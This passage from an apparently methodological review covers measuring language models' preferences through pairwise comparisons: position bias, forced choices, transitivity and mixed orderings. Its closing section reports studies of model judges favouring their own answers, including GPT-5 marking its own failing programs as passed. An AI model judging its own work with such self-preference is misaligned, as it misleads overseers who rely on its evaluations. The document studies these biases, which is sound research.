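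Wang and colleagues measured the bias in Elo points for each of their 20 models. When choosing between questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 483 points, while DeepSeek V3 favoured the second by 374. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the second by 162, which is more than the gap between B and D. The direction can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second of two questions by 284 points, but the first of two work assignments by 196. Researchers therefore can't assume that a bias measured on one kind of material applies to another.

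The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders equally often. The researcher can then add a position term $b$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=\beta_i-\beta_j+a\,b$$

Here $a$ is 1 if question $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive $b$ means the model favours whichever question comes first.

Simply averaging the results from the two orders is not quite enough. The next table takes B's lead of 120 points over D and applies the biases that Wang and colleagues measured:

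| Position bias | B wins when shown first | B wins when shown second | Average | Lead implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% | 120 points |
| 162 points towards the second (as in Claude Opus 4.6) | 44% | 84% | 64% | 98 points |
| 483 points towards the first (as in Llama 3.3 70B) | 97% | 11% | 54% | 28 points |

Averaging still puts B ahead of D, but a strong bias makes the lead look much smaller. More generally, *DIAL* (Cai, Fan et al., 2026) proves that when there is a position bias, the averaged results usually don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry strengths. It is therefore better to estimate $b$ along with the strengths.

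This works only if the comparisons can separate a question's strength from the effect of its position. If a researcher compares B only with D and always shows B first, B's wins could come from either. Showing at least one pair in both orders is enough, provided that the comparisons link all the questions in the pool. Cai and colleagues also tested the effect of ignoring order, using five order-sensitive judges and data in which only 5% of the pairs were swapped. On these data, the method that ignored order predicted human verdicts much less well, while the versions with a position term remained stable.

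### When the model has no preference

Many studies tell the model to reply with only "A" or "B", so it has to pick a winner even when it has no preference. If it picks at random, repeating each comparison will reveal the indifference because the results will be close to 50–50, but comparing each pair only once won't. If a model is indifferent between all 20 questions in a pool and picks at random once for each of the 190 pairs, the top-ranked question would typically win 13 or 14 of its 19 comparisons and could easily be mistaken for the model's favourite.

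Repetition doesn't help if the model breaks ties the same way every time. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it always picked option A, whichever order they used. It picked the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that models have learned to express indifference by always picking the same letter. In support, they show that treating such cases as 50–50 makes the fitted formula predict other choices better for many models.

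An ordinary position bias could produce the same pattern, because position matters most when two options are nearly equal. A model that always picks A may still have a preference. In the last row of the table above, the model picks the first option 97% of the time in one order and 89% in the other, even though it prefers B to D by 120 points. The car example shows only that any preference GPT-4o had was weaker than its bias.

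A more direct approach is to let the model answer "no preference". *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives its judge this option because forcing a choice between two equally right or equally wrong answers would only add noise. The option can change the results a great deal. When *Mind the Gap* allowed neutral answers to questions about values, models often gave them.

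Suppose that, in 30 comparisons with this option, the model picks B 14 times, D 4 times and neither 12 times. If each neutral answer counts as half a win for both, B has 20 wins and D has 10, as in the original example, and B's lead is again 120 points. But the researcher now also knows that the model declined to choose 40% of the time. B won 78% of the 18 comparisons with a winner, which corresponds to a lead of about 218 points.

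Even in a forced choice, it is sometimes possible to estimate how often the model picks at random. Chawla and colleagues add a term for this to the Bradley–Terry formula, because models asked to choose in difficult cases sometimes reply that they are picking at random:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\alpha}{2}+(1-\alpha)\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of random picks. With $\alpha=0.4$ and a lead of 218 points, B wins 67% of the time, the same rate as with no random picks and a lead of 120. One pair can't show which description is right, but several pairs may, because random picking puts a ceiling on every win rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, even the strongest question can't beat the weakest more than 80% of the time.

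A neutral answer can be ambiguous. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference, where the choice seems too minor to matter, from conflict, where both sides matter. A model might find B and D equally important and hard to choose between, or it might find neither important. Its developers may also have trained it to say that it has no preferences. These possibilities are a reason to run the comparisons both with and without the neutral option, and to allow separate answers for "neither matters to me" and "both matter and I can't choose".

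### How many comparisons a pool needs

A pool of $n$ questions contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. For 20 questions, the number of requests depends heavily on the design:

| Design | Requests |
|---|---|
| One full ranking | 1 |
| 30 separate ratings of each question | 600 |
| Each pair once | 190 |
| Each pair once in both orders | 380 |
| Both orders, with four wordings | 1,520 |
| Each pair 30 times, 15 in each order | 5,700 |

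With 5,700 comparisons, the margin of error for the gap between two typical questions falls to about 45 Elo points, from 110 in the example with three questions. It falls because results against the other 18 questions give indirect evidence about the gap between B and D. About 1,900 comparisons, or ten per pair, would give a margin of around 75 points. These figures are based on the assumptions that the Bradley–Terry formula fits and that most of the gaps are moderate.

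That many requests is affordable if the replies are short. Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on all their experiments with 20 models, which included more than 50,000 choices, most followed by a full answer or the start of a task. Larger pools soon become expensive. Autenrieth compared every pair of 144 teaching scenarios ten times, which took 102,960 requests to GPT-5.1. Asking just once about every pair of the 500 items in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* would take 124,750 comparisons. The study used 12,500, choosing new pairs in each of five rounds based on earlier results.

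Choosing pairs in this way works because lopsided comparisons give little information. If one question beats another 97% of the time, comparing them again gives only about a ninth as much information about the gap as a comparison between equals. Comparisons of close pairs are more informative, but it takes many of them to tell which question ranks higher. Using comparisons of that pair alone, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires about 70 comparisons if the true win rate is 67%, and nearly 800 if it is 55%. This is often not worth the effort, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that the comparisons responsible for most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking. If B and D keep trading first place, a researcher can report them as tied and still learn that both beat C.

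A researcher can leave out some pairs, but the remaining comparisons must connect all the questions in the pool. Wang and colleagues divided their 200 questions into 20 groups of ten, with one question from each category, and compared questions only within a group. This works well for comparing categories, since every group includes every category. But no chain of comparisons links questions in different groups. Their relative scores depend on a software setting that pulls all scores towards zero, so the difference between those scores does not measure a preference.

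## Whether the ordering holds when the request changes

Thousands of comparisons show how a model orders a pool of questions under one request. Four checks can help show whether the ordering holds beyond that request. Repeating the request unchanged shows how much of the result is chance. Rewording it shows whether the ordering depends on the phrasing. Changing the length or format of the answer, for instance from one letter to a page of argument, shows whether the ordering depends on how the model has to reply. The fourth check is for *transitivity* within one set of results. If the model picks B (on suffering) over D (on AI safety), and D over C (on mathematical proof), it should also pick B over C.

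A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, at a temperature of 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so repeating the request gives nearly the same reply, even if a small change of wording would reverse the ranking.

### Comparing two orderings

Suppose a researcher asks for a full ranking of the six questions in the invented pool, then asks again in a new chat:

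| Question | Rank in run 1 | Rank in run 2 | Difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (suffering) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D (AI safety) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| A (consciousness) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C (mathematical proof) | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| F (preventing wars) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| E (users' needs) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

*Spearman's rank correlation* uses the squared differences, which add up to 10. For $n$ questions without ties it is

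$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times10}{6\times35}\approx0.71$$

*Kendall's rank correlation* counts pairs instead. The two runs agree on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs and disagree on three (D and A, D and F, C and F), so

$$\tau=\frac{12-3}{15}=0.6$$

Both measures are 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With only six questions, unrelated orderings can reach 0.6 or 0.7 by chance. Of the 720 possible orderings, 49 agree with run 1 at least this well by Kendall's measure, so a random ordering would do so about 7% of the time.

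The correlation also depends on which questions are in the pool. If the researcher adds six dull questions that always rank last and in the same order, Spearman's correlation rises to 0.97 and Kendall's to 0.91, even though the order of D, A, C and F is as unsettled as before. A high correlation over a very mixed pool is weak evidence that the top few places are stable, so it helps to also report how often each question came first.

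### Evidence for coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known case that models have coherent preferences. In most of their experiments, they had a model make each comparison between two of their 500 outcomes ten times, at a temperature of 1. They measured capability by the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. They chose more decisively, picking the same outcome regardless of the order in which the options were presented. They also produced fewer *cycles*, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models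 and are more than a collection of parroted opinions.

The cycle rate has the same weakness as the correlation, because it depends on how far apart the options are. With the win rates from the Bradley–Terry example (67%, 67% and 80%), single choices would form a cycle about 18% of the time, even though the underlying ordering is perfectly consistent. If each step were 600 Elo points instead of 120, the rate would fall to 0.2%. The 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. A model needs little more than a rough sense of good and bad to order most of those consistently, so a list of questions the model thought worth asking is a harder test.

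Mazeika and colleagues tested whether rewording the comparisons changed the utilities of two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the comparisons into six other languages, added typing errors, asked which option the model would select instead of which it prefers, and replaced the labels A and B with colours or numbers. They also put the comparisons after long passages of programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across all of these changes, and the correlations were above 0.99 when the temperature changed.

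This is good evidence that those two models' broad ordering doesn't depend on surface details. But the paper compares the correlations with those of randomly generated utilities, a baseline that almost any sensible ordering would beat. Other models may be less steady. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between city names, its choices depended about as much on the wording as on the cities themselves.

The researchers also changed the format, asking open questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, so the utilities carry over to free answers to a fair extent, but not fully.

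### What happened when models could say "no preference"

The paper reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether this ranking of nationalities depended on forcing the model to choose. It compared every pair of the same 11 countries in both directions, three times each. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

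Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to the question's format, so the answers are poor evidence of a stable preference. They acknowledge that their experiment isn't an exact replication, because they averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates.

A short search in October 2026 found no published reply to this criticism, but the original paper makes two relevant points. First, GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, so its neutral answers could be something it learned to say about nationality even though it still has the preference. Second, the paper claims that models forced to choose between equally valued options pick the same letter each time, which averages to 50–50 over both orders. If so, a forced choice between lives that GPT-4o valued equally shouldn't produce a ranking of countries, but Khan and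 colleagues still found a ranking after averaging over both directions.

It seems likely, then, that GPT-4o did lean towards some countries, but perhaps so weakly that it dropped the lean as soon as it could. The exchange rate makes a weak lean look dramatic. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

where $N$ is the number of lives. If two countries have the same $a$, their utilities are equal when

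$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

When $a$ is small, the model's choices hardly depend on the number of lives, and dividing by $a$ turns a modest difference in $b$ into a large exchange rate. Suppose a model picks ten lives over one life from the same country 64% of the time, and also picks one Japanese life over one American life 64% of the time. The exchange rate is then ten American lives to one Japanese life, although neither preference is strong.

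One could test the rival explanation by asking GPT-4o to choose between saving one person and saving a hundred, with the neutral option still available. If it still expressed no preference, its neutrality would look like a stock reply to questions about the value of lives.

Khan and colleagues also tested format changes on questions unrelated to Mazeika's experiment. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or had the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of average human answers across countries. That benchmark is rather low, because national averages differ much less than individuals do. The study also didn't test people with the same format changes.

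In another experiment, the models judged pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in opposite cultural tones, with six contrasts such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the average significantly on three contrasts, as did telling the model to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Rating each letter alone instead of comparing the two also made a difference on three, and changing the number of points on the scale made a difference on five. Some of these changes could reasonably affect a rating, since a coach and a hiring manager may want different things from a letter. But a user who asks for scores from 1 to 10 rarely thinks about the number of points on the scale.

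Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Röttger and colleagues that small changes in phrasing could shift a model's answers by more than the differences between preferences that researchers wanted to measure.

### Short answers and long ones

People mostly see a model's values in long replies, while researchers mostly measure them with one-letter answers. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the two in small models from five families (Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo), each before and after post-training. For the short answers, the models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who eats your food without asking. Each action came with a set of values it supported. A rating system designed for team games then scored 301 values by treating each choice as a win for the chosen action's values over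 the other action's values.

For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values behind each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it tended to appear.

The two sets of scores correlated only weakly, though somewhat more strongly after post-training. The values in answers with 5 arguments differed noticeably from those in longer answers, while answers with 10 and 20 arguments gave more similar results. The everyday dilemmas produced more consistent orderings than opinion questions on subjects such as crime and health.

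Before reading a weak correlation as inconsistency between formats, one needs to know how well each format agrees with itself. Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation between them, and a standard formula, also due to Spearman, estimates by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{\text{short}}\;r_{\text{long}}}$$

The two terms under the root are the correlations of each format with its own repeats. If short answers correlated with their repeats at 0.7 and long answers at 0.5, a model with identical values in both formats would still show a correlation of only about 0.59 between the two formats.

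Nair and Wang repeated the long answers ten times at a temperature of 0.9. OLMo's repeated answers agreed poorly with one another, which they suggest may explain why its short and long answers correlated weakly. The two methods also measure different things. In the short version, a value wins because the model picked an action associated with it, perhaps for some other reason, while in the long version the model explicitly arranges arguments by preference. The study is therefore better evidence against treating the two kinds of score as interchangeable than for a change in the models' values. The equivalent test for the running example would compare B's place in the paired choices with how early B's subject appears when the model explains at length which questions matter.

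### When choices go round in a circle

In the running example, B beat D 20 times in 30, and D beat C equally often. Suppose B now beats C only 12 times instead of 24. The model would then usually pick B over D, D over C, and C over B, so no single ordering would describe its choices.

Fitted to the new results, the Bradley–Terry model still produces an ordering, with B only about 15 Elo points above D, and D about 15 above C, which is effectively a three-way tie. It predicts roughly 16 wins in each comparison, but the actual counts were 20, 20 and 12. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, a mismatch this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The fitted strengths alone suggest that the language model barely distinguishes the questions, when it clearly favors one question in each pair.

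Researchers use a stricter condition too. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that if B beats D at least half the time, and D beats C at least half the time, then B beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

$$p_{BC}\ge\max(p_{BD},\,p_{DC})$$

The original 80% passes, since it is more than 67%. Twelve wins in 30, or 40%, falls short by 27 percentage points. Eighteen wins, or 60%, would also fail, even though B would still usually beat C and there would be no circle.

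Chawla and colleagues used this condition to test whether a single ordering with random noise could explain models' choices. They asked seven open-weight models (7 to 35 billion parameters) to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, with random letters as labels.

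Some violations will occur by chance, so the researchers needed to know how many to expect. They scored each item by its average win rate, then fitted a curve that estimated the probability that one item would beat another from the gap between their averages. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of results and compared the number of violations in these with the number in the real results.

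The real choices contained significantly more violations than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. This held within each single wording and order, so the excess didn't come from mixing prompts. It was often small, though, and with so many comparisons even one percentage point can be statistically significant. Averaged over triples, the excess ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas.

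Mazeika and colleagues found low cycle rates, but in the largest models and with outcomes that were often very far apart, which may explain the difference from this result. Their formula also lets the noise differ between items, while strong stochastic transitivity assumes equal noise. Suppose B, D and C have average values of 1.5, 1 and 0, but B's value varies much more from one occasion to the next ($\sigma=2$, against 0.5 for D and C). Under Thurstone's formula, B beats D 60% of the time, D beats C 92% and B beats C 77%. This violates the strong condition, even though the average values have one clear order.

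Unequal noise cannot produce a circle, because the question with the higher average value always wins more than half the time. If a larger sample confirmed B's 12 wins in 30, that result would therefore be evidence against both kinds of single ordering. Chawla and colleagues report one such circle in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

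### Several orderings instead of one

A circle can arise from orderings that are each perfectly consistent, as students of voting have known for centuries. Suppose the model follows one of three orderings, each a third of the time:

| Ordering in use | B or D | D or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, C | B | D | B |
| D, C, B | D | D | C |
| C, B, D | B | C | C |

Over 30 comparisons of each pair, B should beat D 20 times, D should beat C 20 times, and B should beat C 10 times. The counts in the altered example are 20, 20 and 12, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The three orderings might come from thinking about, for example, harm, urgency and intellectual interest, but we can't tell that from the choices alone.

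Chawla and colleagues built this idea into the Bradley–Terry model. On each comparison the model uses ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, and each ordering has its own strengths $s_{ik}$ and its own share of random picks $\alpha_k$:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sum_k\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\frac{s_{ik}}{s_{ik}+s_{jk}}\right]$$

They allowed up to five orderings and let the data determine how much weight each received. To summarise the weights, they calculated an effective number of orderings, $e^{-\sum_k\pi_k\ln\pi_k}$. This is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 3 if three share it equally. The results varied greatly:

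| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.0* | 1.1 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge reliably. Values near 5 also need caution, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five orderings less accurately than four or fewer in tests on simulated data.

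A mixture of several orderings will always fit the existing data at least as well as a single one, so the researchers also used both to predict choices for pairs they had left out. In most cases the mixture did as well as or better than the single ordering, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

Averaging the existing human answers to the car dilemmas can hide the fact that they split into three orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common ordering protects children and pregnant women. The second protects doctors, executives and people who obey the traffic signals, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B used a single ordering that resembled the most common human one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.68. Its overall ranking was almost uncorrelated with that of the older Gemma 3 12B (0.06), so a ranking from one version of a model may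 not hold for its successor.

### What the city populations show

Chawla and colleagues interpret the several orderings in moral choices as competing systems of value. They describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", formed from text by millions of authors and feedback from many annotators. But four of the seven models also needed several orderings for city populations, a factual matter that has one right answer and doesn't involve values.

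The researchers call this structured confusion. DeepSeek-R1's dominant ordering ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, forty-first of 50 cities, but two other orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, each ranked it third. The model seems to have had two very different estimates of Denver's size. Qwen 2.5 had a similar problem with Louisville.

That explanation is plausible for the cities, but it weakens the researchers' account of the moral choices. They used the same formula to find several orderings in both, and called the moral orderings values and the city orderings mistakes because of what the questions were about. Several orderings of the car dilemmas could also reflect confusion, for example about whether choosing a person meant saving or sacrificing them. In the pool of questions, a model might read "important" as urgent on one occasion and as profound on another, so describing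 its choices would take two orderings even if it didn't hold two sets of values.

A mixture of orderings may not explain all the violations. The fit gave both Gemma models a single ordering for city populations, yet both violated strong stochastic transitivity more than expected by chance. On that task, the mixture predicted new pairs little or no better than a single ordering, even though the fits for four models used several orderings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from noise correlated across items, and that no evidence other than the choices confirms the orderings they found.

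Another possibility is that the basis of comparison changes with the pair. A model might compare B and D by how much harm is at stake, but B and C by how interesting they are. Strong preferences can sometimes distinguish this from a mixture. In any ordering that puts B above D and D above C, B is also above C, so every mixture of orderings must satisfy

$$p_{BC}\ge p_{BD}+p_{DC}-1$$

With two rates of 67%, a mixture requires B to beat C at least 33% of the time, so the 40% in the altered example is consistent with one. If B had beaten C only twice in 30, a mixture would be very unlikely, and a shifting basis of comparison would be the better guess.

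### Stable orderings of the wrong thing

Gemma 4 31B's single ordering of city populations reflects what it had learned about cities and is not evidence that it cares more about New York than about Denver. A model could likewise rank questions by importance very consistently because it has learned which ones people usually consider important. Better knowledge would make the ranking more coherent, so this explanation predicts Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence rises with capability. It also predicts their finding that more capable models have more similar utilities. They suggest that overlapping training text causes this convergence.

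They also looked beyond the models' answers by training *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to predict each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. So the information behind the ordering exists inside the model when it reads an outcome, but that would also be true if the model were estimating what most people would prefer.

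A stable ordering can also belong to a character the model is playing. In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B chose between policies while answering as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, which couldn't happen if the answers were mostly noise. Those it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One model can therefore produce several orderly sets of preferences, depending on the role it is given. The assistant persona may be steadier than these roles because post-training reinforces it, but consistent answers alone don't show that its preferences are more than those of another character.

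A model can pass most of the tests by following a rule unrelated to value. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose which city to "put first" by the alphabet, which gives an ordering that is transitive and would stay the same however many times the request was repeated. Only rewording the request revealed this rule. Some misreadings of the request would go undetected even then. If every version leads the model to judge which question is better written or more useful to humanity, it could choose B every time without wanting B answered.

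## Rating a question's quality and preferring it

A score for a question can express a judgement that the question is good, a prediction of how people would rate its importance, or a preference for working on it over others. A doctor might think cancer is the most important subject in medicine, expect most people to agree, and still choose to study sleep.

Suppose that three separate requests produce these invented scores for B (on suffering) and C (on mathematical proof):

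| Request | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| How good is this question? | 10 | 9 |
| How important would most people call it? | 10 | 5 |
| How much would you like to work on it? | 6 | 9 |

These scores are consistent with one another. Answers to B tend to survey familiar positions, while C leads to definite theorems, and a model could favour the second kind of work while rating B more highly. In the first chat, B scored 10 and C scored 8. A mixture of three quarters judgement and one quarter prediction gives exactly those scores, since C would get

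$$0.75\times9+0.25\times5=8$$

and B gets 10 either way. Preference needn't contribute anything to the result, and if the user then let the model choose a question to work on, it would pick C.

"Score these questions" is usually a request for a judgement or a prediction. The wording doesn't mention anyone's wishes, and most published scores out of ten are marks or reviews. A user who wants scores is also more likely to want help choosing a good question than to want the model's tastes, and post-training rewards helpful replies. This argument rests on ordinary usage, but one could test it by asking for a judgement, a prediction and a preference in separate new chats and checking which set of scores best matches those from the unspecified request. Asking directly about preference makes the request clearer, though the model may be unable to report its preferences accurately.

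### How well models judge interest and novelty

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of mathematics problems with people's. They recruited 63 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. The full set had 18 problems: eight from American school competitions, an altered version of each, and two controls, including "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, rated the same problems 20 times each.

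The models' average ratings of interest explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the human raters in half, one half's average ratings explained 72% of the variation in the other's. So the best models, from Mistral, predicted the human averages about as well as other people did. The easy sum probably made the ratings easier to predict, since almost everyone would put it near the bottom.

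The models were worse than people at separating interest from difficulty. For a typical person, difficulty explained 47% of the variation in interest. The figure was at least 90% for the reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and above 80% for most of the others. Some of this gap may be noise, because each person rated each problem only once. The reasoning models also wrote more working for the competition problems that they rated as more interesting. This may reflect difficulty rather than curiosity, because hard problems need more working and these models rated hard problems as interesting. The pattern also disappeared on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

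Evidence on how well models judge model-written problems is more relevant to a model scoring its own list. The researchers had three models write 90 problems, discarded the invalid ones and collected 360 ratings of the rest from 30 people. No model's ratings closely matched the human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.34, which corresponds to about 11% of the variation and was not statistically significant. But the problems may have differed too little to rank well, since all of them were written to be interesting.

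Models' judgements of novelty can depend heavily on how the request is worded. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on research ideas from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The novel ideas came from accepted papers with ratings in the top tenth of their area. Most reviewers had praised these papers' originality, and none had disputed it. The less novel ideas came either from rejected papers that met the opposite conditions or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote each idea in one pass without consulting the literature. The researchers assumed that Claude's ideas were less novel than the accepted ones. To check this, they had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs without knowing their sources, and the professor chose the human idea every time.

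One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel. On pairs that included one of Claude's ideas, GPT-5.4 was 52.6 percentage points less accurate with the second prompt than with the first, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Where the verdict changed, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, even if some of the researchers' labels are wrong too.

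The first prompt asks what reviewers said, while the second asks for the model's own judgement. This looks very much like the difference between prediction and judgement, though the first prompt also reveals that exactly one of the ideas is novel. The size of the effect depended on the judge and the material. On pairs of human ideas, switching prompts changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. Someone ranking questions should therefore try both "Which question is more important?" and "Which question would experts call more important?", since the rankings could differ.

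### Systems that score their own research ideas

Some automated research systems choose among their own ideas by judging them, much as a chatbot scores its own questions. In *Tree-of-Ideas* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a DeepSeek model writes research ideas, reviews them, checks them for novelty and discards those that fail. The surviving ideas averaged 6.27 out of 10, compared with 6.29 for ideas from published papers. But language models assigned these scores using written criteria, so the scores are better evidence that the ideas satisfy model judges than that the ideas are good. The test also covered only five ideas on each of six topics.

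Sternlicht and colleagues provide a comparison with expert review. They tested the novelty judge from another system, AI-Scientist, on their own set of ideas, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The judge searches a database of papers until it reaches a verdict. It did worse than simply asking the same model whether an idea was novel. The cheapest simple prompt beat it and a second purpose-built judge by 8 to 29 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. AI-Scientist didn't write the ideas in this test, so the results don't show how well its judge scores the ideas it does write.

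There is less evidence from later results. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Si and colleagues that many model-written ideas score substantially lower after someone has carried them out, especially on feasibility. To test a system's scores for its own ideas, researchers would need to carry out some of the ideas it rejected as well as those it kept. It is hard to imagine such a test for questions, because it isn't clear what result would show that B deserved a 7 instead of a 10.

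### Do models favour their own text?

*Self-preference bias* is a tendency to rate one's own text more highly than it deserves. Zheng and colleagues reported signs of it in models in 2023. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that leading models could recognise their own text and favoured it. According to the summary in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), models that recognised their own text better showed more bias, and further training strengthened both tendencies.

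A model's preference for its own answers is usually measured as the gap between the scores it gives its own answers and the scores it gives others'. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) objects that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and proposes comparing the model's score for its own answer with an outside assessment of the same answer.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, apply the same idea to rankings. They had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, in random order and without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

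$$\text{bias}=\text{average rank from the other seven judges}-\text{rank from its author}$$

If the other judges place an answer third on average and its author places it first, the bias is 2. Across all the models, the average was 1.22 places. The other measures often gave a different picture, as these four models show:

| Judge | Places higher it ranked its own answers | Its scores for its own answers, relative to other judges' (0–5 scale) | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
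|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above nearly all the others, probably because it scores all answers strictly. Claude's 0.97 was about as much as it could gain, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average. Qwen usually ranked its own answers below the others, but not as far below as the other judges did.

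Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on seeing a name. Ansari and colleagues suggest that shared style or preferred kinds of evidence may explain it. For example, if a model tends to list exceptions in its answers and to rank answers that list them higher, it would rank its own answers higher than other judges do, even without favouring them for being its own. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

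A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between their own wrong or inferior answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from another model. On one multiple-choice exam, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, but it also chose other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Only the 19-point difference suggests self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Across all their tests, which used mostly older models, this comparison removed about 90% of the apparent bias.

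Objective criteria don't remove self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the programs to check. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed for its own programs as for an unrelated model's. This could still be a blind spot rather than favoritism, because a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when checking. On another set of tasks, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in paired comparisons than in scoring. Paired comparisons are otherwise a good way to rank a pool of questions, but this bias matters if the pool includes questions from other sources.

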